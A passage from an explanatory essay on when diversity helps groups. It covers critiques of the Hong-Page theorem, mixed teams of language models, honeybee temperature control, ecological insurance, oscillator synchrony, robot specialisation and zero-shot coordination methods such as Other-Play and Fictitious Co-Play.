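| Start (value) | Solver A ends at | Solver B ends at | Solver C ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.5) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1) | d | d | d |

Solver A is the best, with an average of 0.75 against about 0.69 for each of the others. A and B together always reach d. B and C together get to c from any of the first three points, for an average of 0.81, so they outperform A by the theorem's own measure, although Romaniega says that a group without A could not do so here. Two weaker solvers can therefore sometimes beat the best one without its help, even though the proof relies on having every kind of solver in the random group.

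The treatment of copies matters more for real teams. Thompson remarks that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people probably would not. Language models fall in between, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

Page defends the theorem as an extreme case. Its conditions are strong because the random group must always win, and he says one can equally well write down conditions under which ability wins. Romaniega proves such a theorem, in which solvers can disagree and reach deadlock and the diverse group is slightly less competent. The philosopher Mayo-Wilson draws a modest lesson from Hong and Page, that it is not a conceptual truth that the best team consists of the best individuals. The theorem supports this lesson, but the claim that random groups often win rests on the simulation.

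### Diversity or randomness?

Thompson reproduced the simulation but said it had little to do with the theorem or with diversity. The ring breaks condition 3 because, if no solver can look more than 20 points ahead, all solvers get stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest is among the next 20. On a ring of 2,000 points, the chance of that is about 1 per cent.

To test whether diversity explained the random group's success, she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. All of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation illustrated how adding randomness often improves an algorithm, which computer scientists already knew.

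Grim and colleagues reply that the measure of diversity was flawed. It compares two lists position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different, although both solvers try the same three steps. The researchers then built groups to cover as many different step lengths as possible, without using chance, and these groups clearly beat the random ones. This answers Thompson's point about randomness, because a group benefits from having a member who can take a step the others can't, and a random draw is just one way to get such a member.

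### When ability carries over

A more damaging problem is that the "best" solvers in the simulation are mostly lucky. An expert should be able to handle new problems of the same kind, but because every value on the ring is random, a solver's success on one ring doesn't predict its success on the next. Over 100 rings, Grim and colleagues found that each of the 12 step lengths appeared among the best solvers at roughly similar rates.

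The researchers therefore made the rings smoother. They gave random heights to only some of the points and joined these with straight lines, so that neighbouring points had similar heights. Solvers that did well on one ring now tended to do well on others. Nearly all the best solvers had a step of 1, which lets a solver climb any slope to the top. As the rings became smoother, nearly all of them also had a step of 12, the longest available, which lets a solver jump across a valley.

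Once the random heights were more than about four points apart on average, the group of the best solvers consistently beat the random group by a small margin. With heights six points apart, the best solvers scored 0.760 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.756 for the random group.

Random groups regained their advantage when solvers had a wider choice of steps. As a rough rule, they won when the longest step was at least three times the average distance between the random heights. They also regained it when all the solvers searched from the same point at once and then moved together to the best point any of them had found. Hong and Page had reported no apparent difference between working in turn and working at the same time, but on smoother rings the difference was large. Bigger groups also favoured random solvers, while smaller ones favoured the best. In many cases, a group containing both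 kinds beat either pure group.

So even within this model, the answer depends on the problem and on how the team works. In every version, each solver can also see whether a new point is higher than the old one, so a weak solver can waste time but can't make the result worse. Many real teams lack this advantage. Duijf notes in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* that researchers had not systematically studied the trade-off for small groups that discuss yes-or-no questions, where nobody can look up which answer is better. Language models that vote on an answer are in much the same position.

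### Two varied agents against sixteen copies

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested teams of 2 to 16 language models on seven sets of questions about mathematics, logic, medicine and common sense. The teams either took a majority vote or debated for four rounds. The researchers compared four levels of diversity:

- The agents had the same model and the same instructions.
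- They had the same model but different personas, such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician".
- They had different models but the same instructions.
- They had different models and different personas.

The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are small and were already old by 2026. The researchers kept computing equal across teams by fixing the total number of model calls. The table shows how many agents each kind of team needed to match 16 identical ones, and the highest accuracy each kind reached at any team size.

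| What differs | Agents needed, vote | Highest accuracy, vote | Agents needed, debate | Highest accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.5% | 16 | 65.5% |
| Personas | 8 | 66.0% | 12 | 66.1% |
| Models | 4 | 71.5% | 4 | 71.3% |
| Both | 2 | 76.9% | 2 | 77.4% |

Two agents with different models and personas did slightly better than 16 identical agents. Personas alone added only about half a percentage point to the highest accuracy, while different models added six. Personas added another five or six points when the team already had different models, so the two kinds of diversity worked much better together.

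Yang and colleagues explain this with a model in which each independent source has a chance α of supplying any missing piece of evidence. The share still missing after K sources is (1 − α)^K. If α is 0.3, two sources leave 49 per cent missing and four leave 24 per cent. Adding copies of the same agent increases the number of calls but adds few independent sources, much as it adds little to the effective number of agents.

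More varied writing does not always make agents more accurate, though. On one set of science questions, the researchers measured how varied the agents' written reasoning was. In debates, giving agents personas increased this variety three times as much as using different models did, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points with personas and rose by 1.7 points with different models. A persona such as "careful logician" may change how an agent words a mistake without preventing it.

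The comparison has a serious limitation for anyone choosing a team, because the score for identical agents is the average over three teams, one for each model. If the three had scored 80, 65 and 50 per cent, a mixed team at 68 would beat their average of 65 but fall well short of the team made of copies of the best model. The results show that mixing beats picking one of the three models at random, but not that it beats picking the strongest.

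### When weaker members cost too much

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) compared a mixed team of models with a single strong one. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models each write an answer and another model combines them. The study's alternative, Self-MoA, collects repeated answers from one strong model instead. Self-MoA did better because the weaker models in the mixture lowered the average quality of its answers.

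That is consistent with Chen's finding that three different models beat three answers from the best one, because Chen's models were similarly accurate and mixing them sacrificed little accuracy. The two results suggest that different models help only when they are nearly as good as the best one.

A vote shows how far is too far. Suppose the best of three models is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the other two are equally accurate and err independently. The vote differs from the best model's answer only when both of the others disagree with it. Voting therefore helps only if, in those cases, the other two are right more often than the best one. This gives the condition

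odds that a weaker model is right > √(odds that the best model is right)

If three models decide by majority vote, the best is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, two equally accurate weaker models improve on the best one only if each is right more than 75 per cent of the time. If each is right only 60 per cent of the time, the vote is right 79 per cent of the time, and the team would do better to use the best model alone. If the two weaker models always make the same mistakes, they decide every vote, so each needs to be more than 90 per cent accurate to improve on the best model.

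For numerical estimates, the alternative of asking the best model twice fits into the same kind of condition. Suppose each model's errors average zero, and let the typical size of the best model's errors be 1 and of the other model's be s. If two answers from the best model have errors with correlation r, and the two different models have errors with correlation c, then averaging the different models is better when

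s² + 2cs < 1 + 2r

Chen's correlations for right and wrong answers were 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model and 0.42 between different models. If numerical errors were correlated to the same degree, pairing the best model with a different one would be better than using two answers from the best model, as long as the other model's errors were no more than about 25 per cent larger. If the correlation between different models were 0.7, that limit would fall to 6 per cent. Giving the weaker model's guesses less weight allows a larger gap, but this requires knowing which model is weaker.

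Both conditions assume that the agents answer separately. Working together can do more harm. In *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that on some tasks a strong language model and a weak one did worse together than two weak ones. The researchers attribute this to weak models ignoring, oversimplifying or misreading the strong model's long explanations. The mixed pair had the higher average quality, so average quality can't explain the result. Such a pair also breaks the first condition of Hong and Page's theorem, because a weak agent can make a good partial solution worse.

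A reliable check on each step restores that condition. If a team of programmers keeps a change only when the program then passes more tests, a weak member's bad suggestions waste time but do no other harm, provided the tests are good. The team can then include members who are much worse on average, as long as they sometimes find an improvement that the others miss. Without such a check, as with the models that voted on questions of Colombian law, the others can outvote a member who has the correct answer.

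## How differences in thresholds, timing and roles steady a group

Many groups have to coordinate their actions rather than vote on an answer. The bees in a hive have to keep their young at the right temperature, the generators on a power grid have to keep in step, and a team of robots may have to do several jobs at once. Differences between members can help such groups, even if no member ever corrects another's mistake, by stopping everyone from reacting at the same moment or doing the same job.

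### Why bees should not all fan at once

Young honeybees develop best at about 35 °C. When the nest gets too warm, workers cool it by fanning hot air out and evaporating water. Each worker starts a task without orders, when the stimulus for it, such as heat, passes her own response threshold.

*A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* sets out a simple model in which the stimulus rises by a fixed amount in each period and falls in proportion to the share of workers on the task. Suppose the sun warms a hive by 1 °C a minute, and the whole colony fanning together would cool it by 3 °C a minute. If the bees decide once a minute whether to fan, then

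next temperature = temperature now + 1 − 3 × share of bees fanning

The table compares a hive in which every bee fans above 35 °C with one whose thresholds range evenly from 33 to 39 °C.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 34 |
| Spread thresholds | 36 | 35.5 | 35.25 | 35.13 | 35.06 |

In the uniform hive, every bee starts fanning at 36 °C and stops when the nest has cooled to 34 °C. The nest then warms up again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. In the varied hive, only half of the bees fan at 36 °C, and some of them stop as the nest cools. The temperature settles at 35 °C, where a third of the bees are fanning and their cooling cancels the sun's heat.

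The swings die out only if the thresholds cover a range of more than 1.5 °C, because with a range of W degrees, the nest's distance from its settled temperature is multiplied by 1 − 3/W each minute. But a wide spread makes the colony slow to respond to a larger load. If the sun's heat doubles, two thirds of the bees have to fan, and in the varied hive that many fan only when the nest reaches 37 °C. With thresholds from 34 to 37 °C, the nest would settle at 36 °C.

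The uniform hive overshoots because its bees respond to a temperature that is out of date. If they could sense and correct the temperature instantly, a shared threshold would not make the hive overshoot.

Varied thresholds steady a hive because each bee that fans leaves less for the others to do. In Granovetter's crowds, spreading thresholds around the same average had the opposite effect, making mass action easier to set off, because each rioter gave others more reason to riot.

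### Colonies with one father and colonies with many

A honey bee queen normally mates with many males, and workers with different fathers can have different thresholds. In *Honey bee nest thermoregulation*, Jones, Myerscough and colleagues (2004) tested whether this variety steadies the nest's temperature. They compared four colonies whose queens they had inseminated with one male's sperm with four whose queens had mated naturally. All eight had similar numbers of workers and amounts of brood.

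Jones (2005), in *Genetische diversiteit belangrijk voor stabiele temperatuur van broednest*, an account for Dutch beekeepers, reports that nests averaged 35 °C over four weeks whether the colony's workers had one father or several. The temperature ranged from 33.8 to 36.2 °C in the single-father colonies, but only from 34.6 to 35.4 °C in the others. When the researchers heated the air around the hives to 40 °C for an hour, the temperature varied almost four times as much in the single-father colonies as in the others.

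The team gradually heated two colonies, each with five fathers, and used DNA to identify the fathers of the bees fanning at the entrance. In one colony, two father lines did very little of the fanning and two did a great deal. The other colony shared the work more evenly. Bees that rarely fanned at the entrance may have been cooling the nest from inside.

Four colonies per group is a small sample, and the groups differed in how their queens had mated as well as in the number of mates. But simulations support the explanation. Graham, Myerscough and Jones (2006), in *Modelling the role of intracolonial genetic diversity on regulation of brood temperature*, found that simulated colonies with one father line kept less stable temperatures on average than colonies with 15.

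Foo (2011), in *Effects of Genetic Diversity on thermoregulation in Apis mellifera*, found no link between the number of fathers in naturally mated colonies and how steady the temperature was. But each of those queens had mated with 20 to 37 males. If each father has the same number of daughters, two random workers share a father 5 per cent of the time with 20 fathers, 3 per cent with 37, and always with one. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from the first few fathers.

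Fanning is only part of what keeps a hive's temperature steady. In *Limits and mechanisms of honey bee colonial thermoregulation in the heat*, honey, wax and the bees' bodies accounted for about 90 per cent of the buffering during heat stress by passively absorbing heat. A fair comparison of colonies in a heat test therefore also needs to match their honey stores.

A group can also respond steadily without relying on fixed differences between its members. *Behavioral flexibility promotes collective consistency in a social insect* reports that individual bumblebees responded less to heat when they were in a group, even though the experiment kept their fanning from changing the temperature. The bees seem to have adjusted to each other's presence, which suggests that programs that all follow the same rule could avoid overshooting if each accounted for how many others were already acting.

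Variation in thresholds can also protect a colony against the loss of members. Workers with high thresholds are idle most of the time, and *Adaptive phenotypic variation among clonal ant workers* describes how they can replace busier nestmates that need rest. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* notes that keeping these workers in reserve lowers productivity in the short term.

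### Insurance against bad years

Differences can also help when conditions change from year to year. In 1999 the ecologists Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau proposed the insurance hypothesis, which is that species that respond differently to changing conditions can make an ecosystem both steadier and more productive on average.

Suppose a meadow can grow two grasses. One yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry year, and the other does the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally common, either grass alone averages 6 tonnes a year but swings between 2 and 10. If each grass always covers half the meadow, the yield is 6 tonnes every year. If the grass that suits the weather takes over most of the meadow each year, the yield stays close to 10 tonnes.

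The steadier yield requires only that the two grasses have their bad years at different times. If drought ruins both, planting both gives no protection, just as averaging does not remove an error that all agents share. For the higher average, whichever grass is doing well must also take over more of the field. A firm that always splits its cases evenly between two programs gets the steadiness but not the higher average. The less suitable grass also has to survive until conditions change, and after a long run of wet years there may be no dry-weather grass left.

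### When more variety makes a system less stable

The insurance argument lets species respond to the weather without disturbing each other. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, studied what happens when they do disturb each other. His model has S species in balance. After a small disturbance, each would return to its normal level at rate 1 if left alone. Each species affects any other with probability C, and the strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. When S is large, the system almost certainly recovers from small disturbances if

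s√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly does not if the left side is greater than 1.

Each species feels the effects of about SC others. Random effects partly cancel, so their combined size grows only as the square root of their number. Once this combined effect exceeds the species' own tendency to recover, a disturbance can grow as it passes through the system. With s at 0.2 and C at 0.25, the limit is 100 species. If C doubles, the limit falls to 50.

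May's result is compatible with the insurance hypothesis because the two use different tests of stability. His system counts as stable only if every species returns to its old level, whereas the meadow can keep up its yield even if the mix of grasses changes completely. His formula also assumes that species affect each other at random, which real species don't, so it can't be used to predict how many species a particular ecosystem can hold. It does show that adding members can weaken a group when each new member affects many of the old ones. A new program is less likely to have this effect if it works alongside the others than if its output feeds into all of theirs.

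### Oscillators that keep in step only if they differ

Differences can help a group even when every member has to do the same thing at the same time. Physicists study this kind of coordination with oscillators, which are things that repeat a cycle, such as pendulums or the heart's pacemaker cells. In *Symmetric States Requiring System Asymmetry*, Nishikawa and Motter (2016) found a case in which oscillators could stay in step only if they differed from one another.

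The simulation used seven oscillators in a ring, each with the same pattern of links. The differences between oscillators were therefore not compensating for unequal links, which *Antagonistic Phenomena in Network Dynamics* (2018) treats as a separate, simpler effect. Each oscillator has a position in its cycle and a size of swing. The positions directly push each other apart, but they also affect the sizes of the swings, which tends to bring the oscillators back together. Whether the group stays in step depends on the balance between these two effects.

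The oscillators differed only in how quickly their swings returned to normal size after a disturbance, so they could all still follow the same rhythm. When they all recovered at the same speed, they fell out of step whatever that speed was, and small disturbances grew into a wave that travelled round the ring. When the researchers switched to a tuned set of different speeds, the oscillators fell back into step by themselves. In a ring of three, the most stable arrangement had two nearly equal speeds, about 2.56 and 2.58, and a much faster one, about 4.50.

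This result appeared only under special conditions. The researchers had to search for speeds that worked, and those speeds had to differ considerably. One neighbour also had to influence each oscillator more strongly than the other did.

Zhang, Ocampo-Espindola and colleagues (2021), in *Random heterogeneity outperforms design in network synchronization*, found that random differences can be enough to steady a group when signals take time to arrive and members, as in the hive, react to where the others were a moment ago. A ring of 18 identical simulated oscillators started close together but fell into disorder. When the researchers drew each oscillator's natural speed at random around the same average, the group settled into a common frequency, with all the oscillators at nearly the same point in the cycle.

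The size of the differences between oscillators mattered more than which random set was drawn. At the best levels, almost all of 1,000 random draws worked. Smaller differences left the instability in place, while larger ones kept the oscillators from all sharing a rhythm. The researchers also tried differences designed to let every oscillator follow exactly the same cycle. These had to be several times larger to work, and they failed at every level where random ones succeeded.

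Zhang and colleagues then tested the idea on 16 nickel wires in sulphuric acid, whose electric currents rise and fall every couple of seconds. A computer linked the wires with a delay of about three quarters of a cycle. In all five sets of runs, the wires synchronised better when their resistors varied randomly than when the resistors were equal. But the team had deliberately chosen a delay at which similar wires fall out of sync. With no delay, or a delay of about one full cycle, the wires synchronised without added differences. The experiment is good evidence that random differences can restore synchrony, but not that they help a group that is already synchronised.

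### A little randomness in the right place

A group can also get stuck because all its members behave sensibly. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, gave 4,000 people a colouring task in 230 networks of 20 places. Each player controlled one place, saw only the neighbouring ones, and chose from three colours. The group had five minutes to reach a colouring in which no two neighbours matched, and players earned more for finishing faster.

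Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours and both are purple. Each also has one orange neighbour and one green neighbour. If either switches to orange or green, that ends their clash but starts one with another neighbour, so neither gains by switching, even though the network as a whole may have a solution. If Ana's orange neighbour turns green for no good reason, Ana can turn orange and end the clash with Ben.

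In some networks, three simple programs, or bots, replaced three people. The bots normally chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes, but some chose at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers placed the bots in central, peripheral or random positions.

Northwestern University's *Bad bots do good* reports that groups with centrally placed bots that acted at random 10 per cent of the time solved the task in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for groups made up only of people. Their median time was 103 seconds, compared with 232. Bots that never acted at random, or did so 30 per cent of the time, did not improve on the all-human groups. The helpful bots worked as well as fixing three positions in advance to match a known solution, which is possible only if someone already knows one.

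The improvement in speed is the stronger result. In Shirado and Christakis's experiment, groups succeeded in 20 of 30 sessions with people only and 17 of 20 with the best kind of bot, a gap that could easily be chance. They also tried nine combinations of randomness and position, which makes it more likely that the best one did well partly by luck. Still, the bots also changed how people played with each other, and they helped most on hard problems, as one would expect if they were freeing groups that had got stuck.

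It is less clear that the groups needed a mixture of people and bots. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) report in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* that random choices also help artificial agents solve this kind of task. Thompson asked whether Hong and Page's problem solvers benefited from diversity or just from randomness, and the same question applies here. The position of the bots matters either way, because a random move far from a clash does not help resolve it.

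### Robots that learn different jobs

Robots can learn their differences. Researchers often train a team by trial and reward, and to save time they usually give all the robots one shared policy, meaning the rule that turns what a robot observes into what it does. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, let each robot learn its own policy and measured how far the robots' behaviour diverged:

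1. Collect the observations that the robots make while working.
2. Give the same observation to two robots' policies and measure how far apart their likely actions are.
3. Average this distance over all the observations, then over all pairs of robots.

The distance between two robots is the least that probability has to move to turn one robot's likely actions into the other's. If one robot always pushes with a force of 1 and the other with a force of −1, the distance between them is 2.

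In one test, four robots in a rowboat, two on each side, had to turn the boat without observing which side they were on. The best policies make robots on opposite sides do opposite things. Four of the six pairs then differ by 2 and the other two pairs are identical, so the average difference is 8/6, or about 1.33. Teams that Bettini and colleagues held to this average during training did best, and those held to 0.5 or 2 did worse, so more difference was not always better, as with the oscillators.

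Spare members lower the score, so a low score can mean either that the team has no specialists or that it has plenty of spares. Two robots in opposite roles score 2. Eight robots split between the same two roles score only 1.14, although they cover the same jobs and can lose any one member without losing a role.

Separate policies also helped robots cope with disturbances in a simulation where two robots carried an unevenly loaded beam through a gap. Teams whose robots shared a policy did as well as teams whose robots had separate ones until the researchers added noise to the robots' observations. The teams with separate policies then performed better. A robot with a shared policy had to work out from its observations which end of the beam it was carrying, and noise presumably made that harder.

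In another simulation, two robots travelled into the wind, and one had a shape that could shelter the other. Robots with separate policies learned to travel one behind the other. They kept this formation after the wind stopped, so they were ready when it returned. Robots with a shared policy never learned the formation, because they could not observe which of them had the sheltering shape. The comparison therefore shows that it helps a robot to know its own role, and separate policies provide that knowledge automatically. Bettini and colleagues warn that highly specialised robots cannot easily swap roles, so a team without spares may suffer when one breaks down.

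### When does a division of labour pay?

In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) worked out which tasks reward agents for behaving differently from one another. Each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One rule turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and another combines the scores into a team reward. The gain from difference is the best reward the team can get when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can get when all must divide it the same way.

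The table gives this gain for four agents and four tasks.

| What the team's reward depends on | Task score is the smallest effort | Task score is the average effort | Task score is the largest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst task | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The average task | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The best task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lewis's four campers fit the right-hand column, since one person is enough to search each direction. Every task scores 1 if each camper takes one direction, but only 0.25 if all four divide their time equally among the directions. In the stag hunt, the smallest effort decides the result, so the hunters gain nothing from doing different things. The bottom row contains only zeros because everyone can work on the same task.

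Differences between agents can raise a team's reward when a task's score is higher for an uneven division of the same total effort than for an even one. Mathematicians call such a scoring rule Schur-convex. Amir and colleagues prove that if every task has a strictly Schur-convex rule and the team's reward rises with each task's score, a varied team does better than a uniform one, unless the best uniform plan is for everyone to work on a single task. If an even division scores at least as well on every task, variety brings no gain. The proofs assume that agents can split their effort freely among tasks. If each agent must choose one task, variety also helps when a task's score depends on the average effort and the team's reward depends on the lowest-scoring task, because identical agents would all choose the same task and neglect the rest.

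These predictions largely held in games of navigation, tag and football played by simulated agents that learned by trial and reward. But the advantage of separate policies disappeared when agents with a shared policy could observe more about each other, because the same policy could then produce different behaviour in different agents. The theorem shows when agents benefit from behaving differently, which does not always require separate policies.

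It also doesn't cover breakdowns. With four agents, four tasks and a reward that depends on the worst task, a team of specialists scores 1 and a team that splits its time scores 0.25. If one agent stops working, the specialists' score falls to zero, while the team that splits its time still scores 0.25. Losing a specialist can therefore do the most harm in the tasks that reward specialists most, unless another agent notices the gap and fills it.

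### Do mixed groups of language models cover for a missing member?

El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, reports that mixed groups of language models take on different roles and compensate when a member fails. The study covers 208 runs. In most of them, agents discussed plans for a food delivery app with a €50,000 budget. The usual prompt gave each agent only its own name and the others' names.

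Two other language models labelled the 13,786 messages for five kinds of behaviour, such as assigning a task to someone, agreeing with someone by name or naming specific technologies. A person checked 609 of the messages and mostly agreed with the labels. El Kandoussi then compared the agents' mixes of behaviour on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity averaged 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B.

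This is fairly good evidence that different models behave differently in a conversation, but weaker evidence that they divide up the work, because the labels describe ways of talking. The uniform groups also all used the same model, and copies of a different model might have varied more. El Kandoussi argues that the roles come from interaction, because agents working alone showed almost none of the five behaviours. But an agent alone has nobody to agree with or give tasks to, so much of that result would follow from how the behaviours are defined.

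Similarity depended on the prompt as well as the models. It rose to 0.77 when agents saw each other's real model names instead of neutral ones. It reached 0.89 when agents had no prompt about themselves or the others, so using different models did not guarantee that agents took different roles.

The evidence for compensation is much weaker. The mixed groups included an eighth model that its host had withdrawn, so every call to it returned an error notice that the other agents could see. In the 21 runs of the basic set-up, El Kandoussi counted 13 responses to the failure, in six of the runs. Eight of the responses only mentioned that the agent was missing. In two others, another agent took over its work, and in the remaining three, an agent reassigned it. Responses were more common in some other set-ups, reaching 3.5 per run when the agents spoke in a different order.

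The uniform groups had no failing agent, so their lack of compensation doesn't show whether they would have compensated for one. The failed agent had never contributed anything, so the others did not have to recover from losing its work. One message that counted as compensation thanked another agent for the warning about the withdrawn model and promised to look at alternatives. El Kandoussi did not measure how good the plans were, yet concludes that groups have "a degree of built-in fault tolerance".

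A proper test would remove a working agent from both mixed and uniform groups halfway through a job, then compare how much of the job each group finishes. The uniform groups might well do better, because every remaining agent would have the same skills as the missing one.

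## Working with partners who learned other conventions

A skilled driver from Britain may still turn onto the wrong side of the road in the United States. Computer scientists use the term zero-shot coordination for a similar problem, in which a program must work with a partner it did not train with, with no time to practise together. Programs that coordinate almost perfectly with their usual partners often fail at this, even when the new partner is just as skilled.

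The standard way to train a cooperative team is self-play, in which a program practises with copies of itself and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents this way to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints. Each agent scored about 24 with its training partner, but pairs from different training runs averaged 2.5. In one pair, an agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as a hint to play the second.

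Either meaning would have worked if both agents had learned it. Chance events early in training favour one of several equivalent conventions. The agent then practises only that one, and an unfamiliar partner has no way to determine which it is.

### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating. If they choose the same one, they earn 1 point for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they earn nothing.

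Agents trained together settle on one of the first nine levers and earn 1 point every time. Two agents from separate training runs have a one in nine chance of having settled on the same lever, so they expect to earn about 0.11 points. If both chose the tenth lever, they would earn 0.9. Self-play never leads to that choice, because training partners earn more by agreeing on any of the other nine levers.

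The tenth lever works like a focal point, except that it stands out by its payoff rather than by a name or cultural association. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, finds it by using the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the actions and situations that leave the game unchanged. The first nine levers can swap labels with each other, but the tenth can't swap with any of them because its payoff is different.

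Self-play looks for the strategy that earns most with an exact copy of itself. Other-Play looks for the one that earns most on average when the partner's copy goes through a random relabelling:

best strategy = the π that maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all symmetries φ

where J is the expected score and φ(π) is the relabelled copy. If π is "choose lever 3", the relabelled partner is equally likely to choose any of the first nine, and the average score is 0.11. If π is "choose lever 10", relabelling changes nothing and the score is 0.9.

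In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so the researchers shuffled them separately for each agent during training, a method called Other-Play. The average score between agents that had not trained together rose from 2.5 to 15.3. It reached 22.1 when agents also learned to predict which of their own cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The test was small, but people playing the same decks did better with the Other-Play agent in 15 cases and worse in three.

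Other-Play requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and removing them doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a lever game with two rounds. A pair that matches in the first round can either repeat its choice or switch levers together. Both rules are optimal under Other-Play, but an agent that repeats won't match a partner that switches.

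Other-Play also works only if the partner's designer has chosen a compatible training method. An agent that chooses the tenth lever earns nothing with a partner trained by ordinary self-play. Designers therefore still need to agree on how to train their agents, but they can do so once, without knowing which games the agents will play.

### Practising with good and bad partners

Another approach is to practise with many partners. Much of this work uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many dishes as they can. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced it as a test and found that agents did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with a program that imitated human play.

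Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a method called Fictitious Co-Play, which has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Keep three versions of each: the untrained one, one from when it earned half its final score, and the finished one.
2. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to work with them.

Partners from separate training runs follow different conventions, and including their earlier versions adds different levels of skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

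Paired with a program that imitated human play, the new agent helped deliver 10.6 dishes per game if it had trained with both earlier and finished versions of its partners, but only 4.7 if it had trained with finished partners alone. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Giving the training partners different network designs as well brought no further gain. The differences in skill among them mattered most, and these required no extra training because each training run produces weaker versions anyway.

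In a study with 114 people, teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more dishes on average than teams with any other kind of agent, including one that had trained with a model of human play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. Some complained that other agents got stuck until the person moved out of the way.

### Unfamiliar situations and conflicting codes

Coordination with a stranger can fail even when the partners have no conflicting conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with two guessing games. In both, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and the pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong.

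In the first game, Alice can turn a light on or leave it off, but Bob can't tell whether "on" means cat or dog. Alice can also give up some reward to let Bob see the animal. In the second game, Alice presses one of many buttons. Whichever she presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always guess correctly by checking whether the number is odd.

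Self-play agents fail with strangers in both games. In the button game, they fail only because Bob has never seen the bulbs that a new Alice lights. When the researchers trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he scored perfectly with everyone. In the first game, Bob could not learn what a new Alice means by the light, however long he trained this way.

Gessler and colleagues then tested whether agents in the original Overcooked struggle with strangers because of unfamiliar positions or different conventions. They kept training each agent only with itself, but started its practice games from positions that had come up when strangers played together. In one kitchen, the average score between strangers rose from 138 to 193, close to the 200 that agents scored with themselves. In two others, it rose from 59 to 140 and from 96 to 198, but remained 44 and 71 points below what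 agents scored with themselves. Many of the failures therefore came from unfamiliar positions, which weakens the case that Fictitious Co-Play succeeded by teaching agents to handle different conventions.

However, people bring some conflicting conventions to the game. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that players followed several conventions, and that knowing the most useful one was enough in only half of the situations where conventions mattered. Its training method creates partners that score badly with one another. According to *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), the method also has to prevent self-sabotage, because an agent could score badly with unfamiliar partners by refusing to work with them.

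### One partner, many kitchens

If unfamiliar situations are the main problem, varying the situations may help more than varying the partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained each agent only with copies of itself, but in an enormous range of randomly generated kitchens. An agent trained in a single kitchen can learn to wait on the third square from the left. That habit is useless in a new kitchen, but keeping out of the partner's way still helps.

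In five standard kitchens that the agents had never seen, they worked better with strangers than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained there. In a study with 80 people, they again did better than Fictitious Co-Play agents. They delivered less than agents from a leading method that had practised in the test kitchens, but people rated them as better partners and they bumped into people less often.

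Adding another kind of diversity hurt performance. When Jha and colleagues also made the training partner act randomly half the time, the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect the combination needs larger networks and longer training. Extra practice in one kitchen made an agent better at working with strangers there but worse at working with them in new kitchens.

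Later work has not settled on a best method. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, agree that training with varied partners often falls short, and instead vary the situations by blocking off parts of the game. *JaxAHT* (2026), a large comparison in three games that gave each method the same amount of computing, found that none was consistently best.

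These changes to the surroundings would not solve the game with the light if the same two codes were available everywhere. Gessler and colleagues built kitchens with this kind of conflict, in which only one cook can see the recipe. Every method they tried scored far worse with strangers than self-play agents did with themselves.

### Language models as strangers

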